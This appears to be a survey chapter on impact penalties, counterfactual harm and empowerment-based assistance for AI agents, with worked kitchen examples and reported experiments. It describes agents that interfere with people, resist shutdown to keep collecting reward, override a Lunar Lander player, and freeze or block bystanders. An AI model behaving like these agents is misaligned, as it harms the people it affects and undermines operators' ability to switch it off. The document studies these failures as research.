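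One way around the problem is to keep the default outcome and change the task reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest paying the agent in every state where the task remains done, instead of once on completion. An agent that earns something at each step the vase is intact loses that income by putting it back. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- The finished task may itself have bad effects, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also be large enough to make it ignore them.
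- Some tasks never reach a finished state. A robot that keeps a kitchen tidy, for instance, earns its reward bit by bit all day.
- An agent that is still collecting reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The blender example illustrates the first objection. A reward for every step the blender stays with A would stop the robot from taking it back, but only by outweighing B's loss, however large that loss is.

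Vika offers another fix for tasks that rarely give rewards, which is to restart the comparison whenever the agent earns one. The reference is then what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since its last reward. After the rescue, the vase is safe in the reference, so putting it back on the belt would be a loss. Opening the door earns no reward, so the comparison still starts from a closed door and the agent has a reason to close it. This handles both examples but fails with the pan. If the robot earns its reward when it serves the meal, the comparison restarts with the pan already dirty, and a term that applies at the end gives the robot no reason to wash it. For a task that gives a reward at every step, restarting each time is the same as using the stepwise reference.

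A time limit is a cruder compromise. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) considers an agent that chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing for the same period. During that period, the agent has a reason to close the door behind it, but also to put the vase back. Afterwards, it has no reason to reverse what it did. Naiff and Goel argue that undoing recent changes is often harmless, while undoing old ones can do severe damage because people may have made decisions based on them. If a robot put up a shelf last month and a student has since given away their storage boxes, taking the shelf down does not restore the student's old kitchen. The drawback of a time limit is that the comparison leaves out harm that emerges after the period ends.

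Lindner and colleagues propose starting from a diagram of causes and effects. If the task is to reach a particular goal state, the designer can mark everything that state causes and forbid the agent from interfering with it, but let the agent undo anything else. The vase survives because it was taken off the belt, so the agent must leave it where it is. The door is open before the agent arrives at the store, so the agent may close it. Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a goal state as an open problem. Even with a goal state, the diagram doesn't show how to resolve conflicts between people. A can use the blender and B has none, both because of the delivery, so the robot would have to leave both as they are.

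They also criticize inaction rollouts. A rollout assumes that the agent takes one action and then does nothing, so an agent that plans to jump can't take its landing into account, and a robot that puts oil on a hot stove would be penalized for a fire it intends to prevent. They suggest predicting what the agent will do next instead. In the door example, an agent that always closes doors would then get no penalty for opening one, while an agent that leaves them open would get a penalty of 10. This restores the incentive to close the door, provided that the agent can't avoid the penalty by planning to close the door and then leaving it open.

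All of these proposals compare the agent with an idle version of itself. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes an alternative that Kosoy proposed in 2021 for agents that can hand any decision to a human. Its baseline is how well things would be expected to go if the agent handed over every decision. For the kitchen robot, losses would be measured from what the students could expect if the robot let one of them make every decision. A robot directed this way would be unlikely to leave a pan on the heat. But the designer would have to predict the student's decisions, and A and B would probably give different answers about the milk.

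### Reference states in considerate agents

Alamdari and colleagues used only the initial state in their 2022 paper, describing it as one of the simplest possible references, and left the others to future work. In their set-up, other people act only after the acting agent has finished. If nothing else changes in the meantime, the initial state and the default outcome are the same, so the milk problem cannot arise. This was true in the doll experiment, where nobody else touches the doll until agent 1 has left. The choice of reference starts to matter when the robot and the students use the kitchen at the same time.

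Their formula is easy to rewrite for the default outcome by replacing V(s₀) with V(d), where d is the state that would have resulted from doing nothing for the same length of time. The stepwise reference needs a bigger change because the formula applies the penalty only at the last step. Comparing that one step with doing nothing would ignore all the damage from earlier steps, so the designer would have to apply the penalty at every step.

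At least one later considerate agent uses the stepwise reference. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* rejects the initial state because it may penalize changes the agent did not cause, and the default outcome because penalties for a single action can accumulate over later steps. However, its penalty, which counts only losses, applies to the agent's own prospects, while its empathy term for the other person also rewards gains. The design uses no inaction rollouts, and in the experiments the vats and the trapped person stay where they are unless the agent acts, so the results could not reveal interference with other people's actions.

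None of these experiments therefore tested a one-sided penalty on other people's value measured from the default outcome, although the proof applies to it and it would give the robot a reason to wash its pan. One practical obstacle is that an agent has to work out the default outcome, whereas it can remember the initial state. In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what happens when the agents do nothing. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues let the agents learn this by occasionally waiting, and assumed that nothing changes in any state where an agent had never waited. The results were similar, but the experiments used small grids with a belt that always moves at the same speed. A kitchen robot would have to estimate what several students would have done in an hour without it.

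## Where the default course of events is a poor guide

The proof that no policy can beat the default outcome assumes a world without chance. In a real kitchen, the robot can only simulate the evening that would have happened without it, and the simulation may differ from the real evening by luck alone. Under a one-sided penalty, bad luck lowers the robot's reward but good luck doesn't raise it, so the robot can get more reward by making other people's lives more predictable.

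### Chance

Suppose a student eats whatever the housemates leave from dinner. The leftovers are equally likely to be nothing, a plateful or a feast, worth 0, 5 and 10 to the student (the numbers are made up). The robot can leave the food alone, or it can take charge of the leftovers and serve the same portion every evening. The term is min(V(s), V(d)), where s is the student's real evening and d is a simulated evening without the robot.

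If the robot leaves the food alone and draws the simulated evening separately, the two evenings form nine equally likely pairs. Five pairs contain a 0 and count as 0, three count as 5, and the pair of 10s counts as 10, for an average of 25/9, or about 2.8. If the robot makes every portion worth 5 instead, pairing it with a simulated 0, 5 or 10 gives 0, 5 or 5, for an average of about 3.3. Even a steady portion worth 4.5 gives the robot an average of 3.0, although the student's own average falls from 5 to 4.5.

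A designer can remove this motive by using the same random draw for both evenings, so that housemates who really cook a feast also cook one in the simulation. The designer can also calculate the student's average value with the robot and the average without it, then take the smaller of the two.

| What the robot does | Separate draws | Same draw | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the food alone | 2.8 | 5 | 5 |
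| Serves a steady 5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5 |
| Serves a steady 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Swaps feasts and empty evenings | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5 |

With either change, no option earns more than leaving the food alone. The two changes differ on the swap in the last row, which leaves the average at 5, but the same-draw comparison counts every feast the robot took away. One student may not care which evenings bring the feast, but it matters much more which draws turn out well when each draw is a different patient and the outcome is survival.

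In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues simulated the agent and the default policy with separate random draws. Fixing the random seed would give both the same draw. They suggested this for the no-reward test but did not know how to do it outside a simulator.

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Richens and colleagues calculate harm with a structural causal model, in which hidden noise variables determine everything that looks like chance. They compare two treatments with equal survival rates by keeping each patient's traits fixed and changing only the treatment. Half of the patients would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1 and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 because 10% of patients die of the allergy but would have recovered untreated.

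That figure assumes that the traits are independent. If all the allergic patients would have recovered untreated, the harm would be 0.2, and if none of them would have, it would be 0. The survival rates would be the same in every case, so a trial could not show which case holds. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) argues more generally that observational data cannot determine counterfactual harm without further assumptions, though some assumptions allow an estimate and others give bounds.

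### When doing nothing does harm

The default outcome can also be so bad that almost anything the agent does is an improvement on it. Suppose a robot looks after a man who cannot leave his bed. A day of proper care is worth 20 to him, a day without lunch is worth 12, and a day on which the robot does nothing is worth 2. If the robot measures losses relative to doing nothing, value is capped at 2, so the full day and the day without lunch both count as 2. The robot can then save itself work by skipping lunch, without any penalty. The task reward may cover meals, but the considerate term was meant to protect him from harms the designer forgot to list.

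Driving has the same problem. Krakovna and colleagues noted in their earlier paper that an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would end in a crash. Lindner and colleagues consider the stepwise reference especially risky here, but measuring from the start can also fail if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving.

The obvious remedy is a better default policy, such as following the road or giving ordinary care. The no-interference proof works for any default policy, so the guarantee still holds in a deterministic environment. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that a default policy is hard to define without reference to the task, and Lindner and colleagues say that building one from expert knowledge takes time and is not always feasible. A default policy that drives safely would also be a large part of what the designer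 set out to build.

Researchers differ on what a default is for. Krakovna and colleagues use it to filter out bad outcomes that the agent did not cause, while Lindner and colleagues want it to be safe. Two medical examples from Richens and colleagues suggest that its purpose depends on the agent's responsibilities. A doctor who fails to give the standard treatment harms the patient, because the natural comparison is with that treatment, whereas a passing stranger who does nothing has only failed to help. The robot carer is in the doctor's position, so its default should be proper care.

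Even then, people can disagree about which alternatives the agent had. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead. A collision is 8 seconds away, and the system allows drivers 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. They score the outcomes as 1 for no injury, 0.5 for the fence and 0 for the collision, so hitting the fence is 0.5 better than doing nothing. Bob says he would have escaped unhurt if the car had alerted him, and hitting the fence is 0.5 worse than that. Their analysis traces the disagreement to whether alerting Bob was an option, but doesn't settle who is right.

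### Harm that was coming anyway

Comparing results with the default outcome misses harm the agent causes if someone else would have done the same damage. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone near two camps that it cannot tell apart. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs one of the camps, and it turns out to be the refugees'. The refugees would have died anyway, so a penalty measured from the default outcome is zero.

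Richens and colleagues have a milder case, in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. They compare what happened with a case in which Alice doesn't steal the clubs and Eve still behaves as she actually did. Eve stole nothing, so Bob keeps his clubs, and the whole loss counts as harm done by Alice. They call this path-specific harm because it leaves out the effect that Alice's action has on Bob by changing what Eve does.

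The designer still has to decide which paths to leave out. In one story, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob so that Eve can't torture him to death. Richens and colleagues show that the two stories have the same causal model, yet they judge that Alice harms Bob only in the first. They ignore Eve's response in the first story and include it in the second. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result. Even if a robot had a perfect model of the kitchen, someone would still have to make that moral judgment.

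### When every action changes everything

The same-draw comparison also works poorly where small actions have large, unpredictable effects. Suppose a robot can earn 5 by going shopping. When it crosses the road, it delays the traffic by a few seconds, so ten people miss a bus they would have caught and ten others catch one they would have missed. Catching a bus is worth 1 to each person. A one-sided penalty with the same draw includes the loss of 10 but not the gains, so the robot goes shopping only if α₂ is below 0.5. In the earlier kitchen example, it washes its dirty pan only if α₂ is above 0.5, so no single weight makes it do both.

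Lindner and colleagues call this an inaction incentive. At most penalty weights the agent does nothing, and at weights low enough to let it act, the penalty may no longer prevent real damage. They add that the problem is worse for more capable agents, because they can foresee more of the consequences of each step. Lindner and colleagues are less worried about environments that are sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, since an agent can do most jobs without such actions.

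Comparing each person's expected value solves the bus problem. Before the robot leaves, nobody can tell who will miss a bus, so each person's expected value is the same whether it goes or stays. But the same comparison would show no difference between the two medical treatments, because nobody can tell in advance which patients are allergic. Most people would blame the drug for a death, though they would excuse the robot for a missed bus. One reason may be that treatment 1 gives the same survival rate without the harm, while the robot can't go shopping without disturbing traffic.

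Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, also use probabilities. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and then decides a close election. They do not want to count this as a high impact, since all sorts of small events could have swung the result. They propose describing the world with millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is then

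R = max over w of | P(w | AI on) − P(w | AI off) |

where w is a combination of values for all the variables. If the AI cannot predict how breakfast will affect the vote, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the penalty is small.

An agent's measured impact depends heavily on the choice of variables. Naiff and Goel recount an argument about an AI that slightly alters the Earth's motion, which changes the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact means displaced mass, killing every human is trivial by comparison. Value functions avoid this by measuring what matters to people. Lindner and colleagues see two further difficulties with coarse variables. Chaotic effects can still show up in them, as with the weather, and an advanced agent may change its own description of the world. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of states under the agent's actions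 and under the default, averaged over all outside disturbances. As of 2021, they knew of nobody who had turned this into a working penalty.

### The agent that was never switched on

In Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, "off" means that nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. This differs from an AI that is on and does nothing, because people respond to its presence. Suppose students stop washing up because they expect a robot to do it. Say the kitchen is worth 14 to them if there was never a robot, 6 if the robot stands idle, and 10 if it washes half of the dishes. When the robot washes half, the students have lost nothing compared with an idle robot, but they have lost 4 compared with no robot.

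A default policy describes only what the agent does, so the designer also needs a model of the students' expectations to predict what they would have done if they hadn't expected the robot. To make the alternative a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein send the AI's switch-on signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares its predictions for a world where the signal arrived with those for a world where the gas blocked it.

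People would react to a blocked signal too. They would probably suspect a fault and try again, so the same AI might be running ten minutes later even in the world that was meant to be without it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest methods for making the AI ignore such attempts, but leave the details to other work. They also propose keeping the AI in a sealed box, so that nobody could see whether it was on and its presence alone would not change anything.

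A household robot can't work in isolation from people. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that low impact may be impossible once people can see that an AI has acted, because the news alone could affect economic policy or the development of AI. Every penalty weight might then either stop the AI from acting or allow it to have a large impact. A penalty only for reducing people's attainable value is less exposed to this problem, because the agent isn't penalized for news that harms nobody.

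The reference also becomes complicated when there are several agents. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two AIs that have to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each computes one coordinate and assesses its impact as if the other were off, in which case the laser would miss anyway. Each can therefore count its own output as low impact, and together they deflect the asteroid. The scheme breaks down if the AIs can observe each other, as two robots sharing a kitchen constantly would, because each then has to reconcile what it sees with the assumption that the other is off.

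### Stopping established help

People's reactions matter most when an agent has been helping for a long time. Suppose a robot has done an older neighbour's shopping for a year, the neighbour has cancelled a delivery service, and the robot now stops without warning. In made-up numbers, the neighbour's situation is worth 12 with the robot's help, 9 with the delivery service and 3 with neither.

| Losses measured from | Reference value | Loss when the robot stops |
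|---|---|---|
| Robot does nothing from today | 3 | 0 |
| Nobody ever switched the robot on | 9 | 6 |
| Robot carries on as usual | 12 | 9 |

The first reference can never show a loss when the robot stops helping, because stopping is the same as doing nothing from today. The second counts the loss of the delivery service that the neighbour gave up because of the robot. The third treats the help itself as something the neighbour is entitled to.

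Beckers and colleagues handle such cases with a default utility, a level of wellbeing that a person can reasonably expect. They say an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if taking it, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. If Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs, Robin misses a benefit but is not harmed. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, however, the default is to get them, and Batman's decision harms Robin. Likewise, not tipping harms a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where waiters do not expect tips.

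Richens and colleagues reach similar verdicts with a default action. A shop clerk who withholds golf clubs harms a customer who has already paid for them, but someone who decides against giving a gift harms nobody. Beckers and colleagues object that, on this account, a default action can never count as harmful, even when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison. To determine whether the medicine did harm, it should be compared with no treatment, whatever the guidelines recommend.

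Definitions of harm based on a default utility also face objections. Suppose Alice steals money from Bob and Eve, out of pity, gives him the same amount. Bob is back at his default utility, so the theft no longer counts as harm. Similarly, the robot that abandoned the neighbour's shopping avoids the penalty if a relative takes over. The quantitative version of Beckers and colleagues' definition also compares each action with the best alternative for each patient. It therefore counts treatment 1 as harmful, because some patients who die under it would have survived with treatment 2.

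The disagreement persists. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) still distinguishes causal from counterfactual accounts of harm, and its causal measure starts from a baseline decision that turned out well. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) continues the work on counterfactual probabilities in models where causes need not determine their effects.

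A considerate term could replace V(d) with a fixed default utility, such as 12 for the neighbour, so the robot would no longer have to simulate a world without itself. But a fixed number brings back the motive to interfere whenever doing nothing would leave someone below it, and it makes the problem with the leftovers worse. With a reference of 5, the robot earns 3.3 on average for leaving the student's food alone and 4.5 for a steady portion worth 4.5.

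Giving notice would reduce the harm of stopping. If the robot warns the neighbour two weeks ahead and keeps shopping until the delivery service resumes, the neighbour ends up at 9. That is no loss compared with a world where nobody ever switched the robot on, but it is still a loss of 3 compared with the robot carrying on as usual. Using the second comparison would therefore penalise the robot whenever it gave up the job.

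## Rewarding other people's options instead of their value

Every considerate term so far needs at least a guess at each person's value function. A robot that has just arrived in a shared kitchen has little to base a guess on, and the students may want different things from one week to the next. The robot can more easily establish what they are able to do. For example, it can work out from the furniture's position whether a student can get to the fridge, without knowing whether the student is hungry.

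A designer can therefore reward the robot for leaving people able to do things, and let the people decide which things to do. This removes some motives to over-help but creates a new one, because using one option usually means giving up others.

### Tasks that others can still start

Alamdari and colleagues included a term of this kind in their 2022 paper. In reinforcement learning, an option is a ready-made routine, such as fetching a parcel, together with a rule for when it ends and the set of states in which someone can begin it. The acting agent's reward has the same form as with the value-based term, except that the expected value to others becomes

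Σ P(I) · [s′ is in I]

where I is the set of states in which someone can begin a particular routine, and P(I) is the probability that this is the routine they will attempt. The square bracket is 1 if they can begin it in s′ and 0 if they can't. When all routines are equally likely, the sum is the share of them that people can still start.

The term gives no reward for finishing someone's task or speeding it up. In the Cookies kitchen, the next agent can bake whether or not the oven is warm, so the acting agent leaves the oven alone at any α₂. Unfortunately, the robot also leaves the dirty pan unwashed, because a student who needs four more steps can still cook. The designer could define the routine so that it begins with a clean pan, but then the robot also earns reward for washing pans that other people left dirty.

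The designer can avoid rewarding such gains by counting only routines that people could have begun when the agent arrived. The agent then earns nothing for adding a new routine. In a kitchen where nothing changes by itself, this version of the term passes the no-reward test, as the one-sided penalty does.

When other people are using the kitchen, the robot again has a motive to interfere, and it is stronger than before. Suppose A is about to drink the last of the milk. Afterwards neither A nor B can start drinking milk, so both routines count as lost. If the robot hides the milk where only B will look, B's routine survives. With value functions and equal weights, hiding the milk only tied with leaving it out. Here hiding it scores higher, because the term gives A no credit for having enjoyed the milk.

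Alamdari and colleagues also give a version that multiplies each bracketed term by the value of the state to the person who will use the routine. This restores some information about how much people gain, but it can create the wrong incentive when values are negative. If every step loses a point and nothing earns any, a task that someone can start has a negative value, while one that nobody can start counts as zero, so the agent would do best by making the task impossible.

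### The mail-room key

The experiment with this term takes place in a small grid with a locked mail room. Five other agents, A to E, may each want to collect a parcel, and all of them need the only key. The acting agent fetches the key, collects its own parcel and leaves the key at one of three storage places, losing 1 point per step. It doesn't know which of the five will come next and treats them as equally likely. With α₁ at 1, the result depends on α₂:

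| α₂ | Where the agent leaves the key | Who can reach it | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1, the nearest place | C and D | 40% |
| 5 | Room 2 | A, B, C and D | 80% |
| 25 | the common area, far away | everyone | 100% |

Leaving the key in Room 2 instead of Room 1 adds 0.4 · α₂ to the agent's reward, which is 0.4 at the lowest weight and 2 at the middle one. So if we ignore discounting, the extra walk must reduce the agent's reward by between 0.4 and 2 points. Going on to the common area adds only 0.2 · α₂, because E alone benefits, so the agent needs a much higher weight to do it.

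The sum can never exceed 1, so even at the highest weight the agent never gives up more than 25 points for the others. This limit is useful because it stops the agent from giving up too much to do favours. But it exists only because every task is counted as either possible or impossible, so helping someone who is waiting for medicine counts no more than helping someone who is waiting for a catalogue.

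Restricting the term to existing options would change the result. Suppose the key was in Room 1 when the agent arrived. Only C and D could have fetched a parcel then, and they can get into all three storage places, so the agent would put the key back in Room 1 whatever the term's weight. Whether this is better depends on why the key was there. Leaving it in the common area helps three more people, but may be what the owner of the mail room wanted to prevent.

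### Empowerment

The option-based term still requires a list of tasks. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, does without one. It measures how much a person's actions influence which future states come about:

E(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

A is the person's next action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the state that follows. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first entropy is high when many outcomes are possible. The second is the uncertainty left once we know what the person did, so subtracting it removes the variety the person doesn't control. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among their actions.

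For example, a student in a hallway with four doors, each leading to a different room, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If a robot locks two of the doors, the student's empowerment falls to 1 bit. If the robot instead carries the student to a random room whichever door they pick, all four rooms remain possible, but the student's choice doesn't affect which one they end up in, so their empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

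Much of the later work uses *effective* empowerment, which replaces the maximum with the person's actual behaviour. It differs from empowerment much as V^π differs from V∗, and it has a similar drawback to V^π. A student who always walks through the same door has an effective empowerment of 0, no matter how many doors are open.

### Helping without knowing the goal

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants on their ordinary reward plus c times the person's empowerment, where the weight c acts as a caring coefficient. They compared this with goal inference, in which the assistant guesses the person's goal and helps with it.

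In their gridworld, a simulated person is boxed in by heavy blocks that only the assistant can move. When four blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid, an assistant that considered every square a possible goal got the person to the real goal in 50 of 100 trials. It sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant learned nothing new and both were stuck. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 1.9 for an assistant that knew the goal. When the goal-inference assistant had only two candidate goals, one of them correct, it also succeeded every time and took 2.6 steps.

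Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot could change the player's commands but couldn't see the site. Calculating true empowerment would have been too slow, so they ran ten random continuations from each state and rewarded the copilot for the spread of the lander's final positions. Players landed successfully in 33% of games with this copilot and in 17% with a copilot that lacked this reward. They also rated their control over the lander higher, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but that difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of questions.

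Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a measure that a helper could estimate just by watching. They reward it for another agent's choice, which they define in three ways:

- discrete choice is the number of states the other agent can reach within n steps
- entropic choice is the entropy of its state n steps from now
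- immediate choice is the entropy of its very next action

Entropic choice leaves out the subtraction in the empowerment formula, so the student whom the robot carries to a random room has 2 bits of choice and no empowerment. In a world without chance, entropic choice equals effective empowerment.

More choice will probably help an agent because agents with very different goals often benefit from the same things, such as resources and open routes. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a theorem that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping more options open. They add that this guarantees nothing about any one agent.

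Their helpers did well in two larger games. In a foraging game, where two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to pick it, a helper rewarded for the other agent's immediate choice did about as well as one that received the other agent's actual reward. In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for a fleeing agent's immediate choice protected it from its pursuers better than helpers trained on its reward, probably because choice changes at every step but the agent is rarely caught. In both games the researchers calculated choice directly from the other agent's policy, which isn't possible when the other agent is a person.

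Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, connected effective empowerment with reward. They prove that, for a long enough horizon,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) · (average reward)

where β describes how reliably the person picks better actions and e is the constant 2.718. Raising empowerment thus raises a floor under the average reward. But this is an average over everything the person might want, and the proof assumes that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable. A particular person with a particular goal can still lose.

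In a grid with up to ten blocks, their assistant did much better than the *AvE* method on all but the easiest version. They also tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game. In a cramped kitchen, the assistant and a simulated person scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 39 when it tried to infer the person's reward. In another kitchen, the assistant learned some restraint. Although one pot was nearly full, it waited for the person to put an onion in the other pot before adding one there too. No real people took part in these experiments.

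### When people use their options

In Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues found that if c is too high, the copilot overrides the player and hovers. The copilot is rewarded for preserving the player's options, and a lander in the air can still go anywhere. The player wants to land, but landing removes those options.

Franzmeyer and colleagues ran into the same problem when they placed an apple in a dead end. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, the helper blocked the entrance, because an agent in a dead end has few places to go. With a long horizon, it stayed out of the way. The *AvE* method blocked the entrance at horizons of 3 and 12 steps but not at 1. In a separate test where the helper had to hold a door open, *AvE* succeeded only at 3, so no horizon they tried worked for both tests.

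Myers and colleagues give a more serious example. A family with a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason.

Krakovna and colleagues had already objected in 2018 that rewarding an agent for its own empowerment gives it a motive to interfere. The diner with the plate of food is a simple case where the person affected is also the person whose options count. With a full plate, the diner can eat now, eat later or give the food away, and with an empty plate the diner can do none of these. The agent wouldn't preserve the diner's options by holding the meal out of reach, but it might by slowing the diner down or replacing each mouthful. A reward term that pays the agent for doing either fails the no-reward test.

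The obvious repair is to penalize only reductions in empowerment. But as Krakovna and colleagues pointed out with the sushi and the vase, such a penalty can miss a swap of one option for another. Say a student can make tea, coffee or soup, and each choice leads to a different result. The table compares three measures when the robot changes what is in the cupboard:

| What the robot does | Change in the number of possible dishes | Same, counting only the original three | Change in empowerment |
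|---|---|---|---|
| adds cocoa | +1 | 0 | +0.42 bits |
| uses up the soup | −1 | −1 | −0.58 bits |
| uses up the soup and adds cocoa | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A penalty on lost empowerment does not register the swap in the last row, even though the swap would matter to a student who lives on soup. Only the middle measure registers the loss, and it needs a list of dishes. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that it was unclear to them how to define an empowerment-based measure that would avoid the motive to interfere.

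Empowerment also counts options that nobody cares about, as Alamdari and colleagues point out. If the robot installs a lamp with 16 colours that the student can set independently of what they cook, the student gains log₂ 16 = 4 bits, more than twice the 1.6 bits from choosing a dish. A robot rewarded for empowerment could keep increasing its reward by installing more such lamps.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

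Work with language models has used empowerment in a way that avoids several of these problems. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write what the programmer would obviously have written anyway and then stop. A programmer typing boilerplate has little influence on the program because the next line is predictable. The programmer's influence is greatest at the next real decision, so the assistant should help them reach it and leave it to them.

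The training needs no feedback from users. For each point in an existing program, a language model estimates the probability of the text that follows. The assistant then learns to suggest the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Ellis and colleagues used a threshold of 1 in 16 in their user study. At that threshold, the assistant can suggest four words with a probability of 0.9 each, because their combined probability is 0.66. If the fifth word has a probability of 0.05, the combined probability drops to 0.03, so the suggestion ends after the fourth.

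Eighteen people tried this assistant and the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is small and now old.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

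Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the trained assistant. Its shorter suggestions may explain some of this preference, but in tests with a simulated programmer, it also led to more correct programs than an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens. All the tasks were competition problems, which differ from everyday programming.

The assistant was more helpful here when it gave less unrequested help, but it had little opportunity to over-help in other ways. It could only suggest text, which the programmer could refuse, and its training rewarded matching what a programmer had already written, so it could not get more reward by keeping a decision open. Ellis and colleagues expect that future assistants could carry out a person's predictable actions automatically. That would bring back the problem of the preheated oven, because a person may not want someone else to take an action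 even when it is predictable.

The method also accounts only for the programmer's next action. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, warns that optimizing for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their long-term empowerment. A measure with a short horizon could also miss this long-term harm.

### Disempowering a bystander

Everyone in these studies was the person the assistant worked for. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander, someone whom the assistant affects but doesn't serve. They define bystander disempowerment as

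D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps discounted. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The reference assistant picks its actions at random.

They also prove a condition under which this happens. Some actions increase the user's empowerment but reduce the bystander's. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if it picks these actions so much more often than the reference does that the resulting losses exceed the bystander's other gains. The condition mostly just adds up gains and losses, but it shows that the problem depends on what the assistant chooses to do, since a layout that offers harmful trade-offs does no damage if the assistant doesn't take them.

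Yang and colleagues' test suite, Disempower-Grid, generates small grids with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal square, earn 1 point on arrival and then receive a new goal. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to help with the user's inferred goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

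| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. Giving the assistant greater ability did not always make things worse for the bystander. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, and Yang and colleagues suspect that it therefore gets in the bystander's way less often.

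In the worst layouts, an assistant that could only push boxes shoved them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. It did this when maximizing the user's empowerment but not when inferring the user's goal. An assistant that could also pull built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it until the user came that way. In a layout where the bystander started out trapped in a corner, an assistant that could move any box left the bystander there, because the user never had a goal in that corner. The assistant with the power to freeze used it whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

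Yang and colleagues offer an explanation for the gap between 27% and 96%. The bystander's movements disturb an assistant pursuing the user's inferred goal, and freezing the bystander stops them. An assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment gains less from freezing because the empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random. If that is right, the low figure depends on this simplification, and an assistant with a better model of the bystander might find freezing worthwhile.

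Whether an assistant counts as disempowering the bystander also depends on the reference assistant. A random assistant moves boxes around and sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident, so leaving the bystander in the corner counts as disempowerment. It would not count if the reference were an assistant that does nothing. In the last row, the random assistant presumably also freezes the bystander now and then, which would lower the standard for the trained assistants.

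The rates are also specific to these grids. Each has only 25 squares, and the generator is designed to surround the user with boxes. The estimate of empowerment covers three steps, in which the person makes one move and then everybody moves at random, and it measures only where that person ends up. The experiment shows that an assistant with no reason to harm anyone can easily do so, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in an office.

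### Counting the bystander too

As a first remedy, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally. They tested this on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which agents had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across the 106, the bystander earned significantly more reward than with the user-only assistant, and the user earned significantly less.

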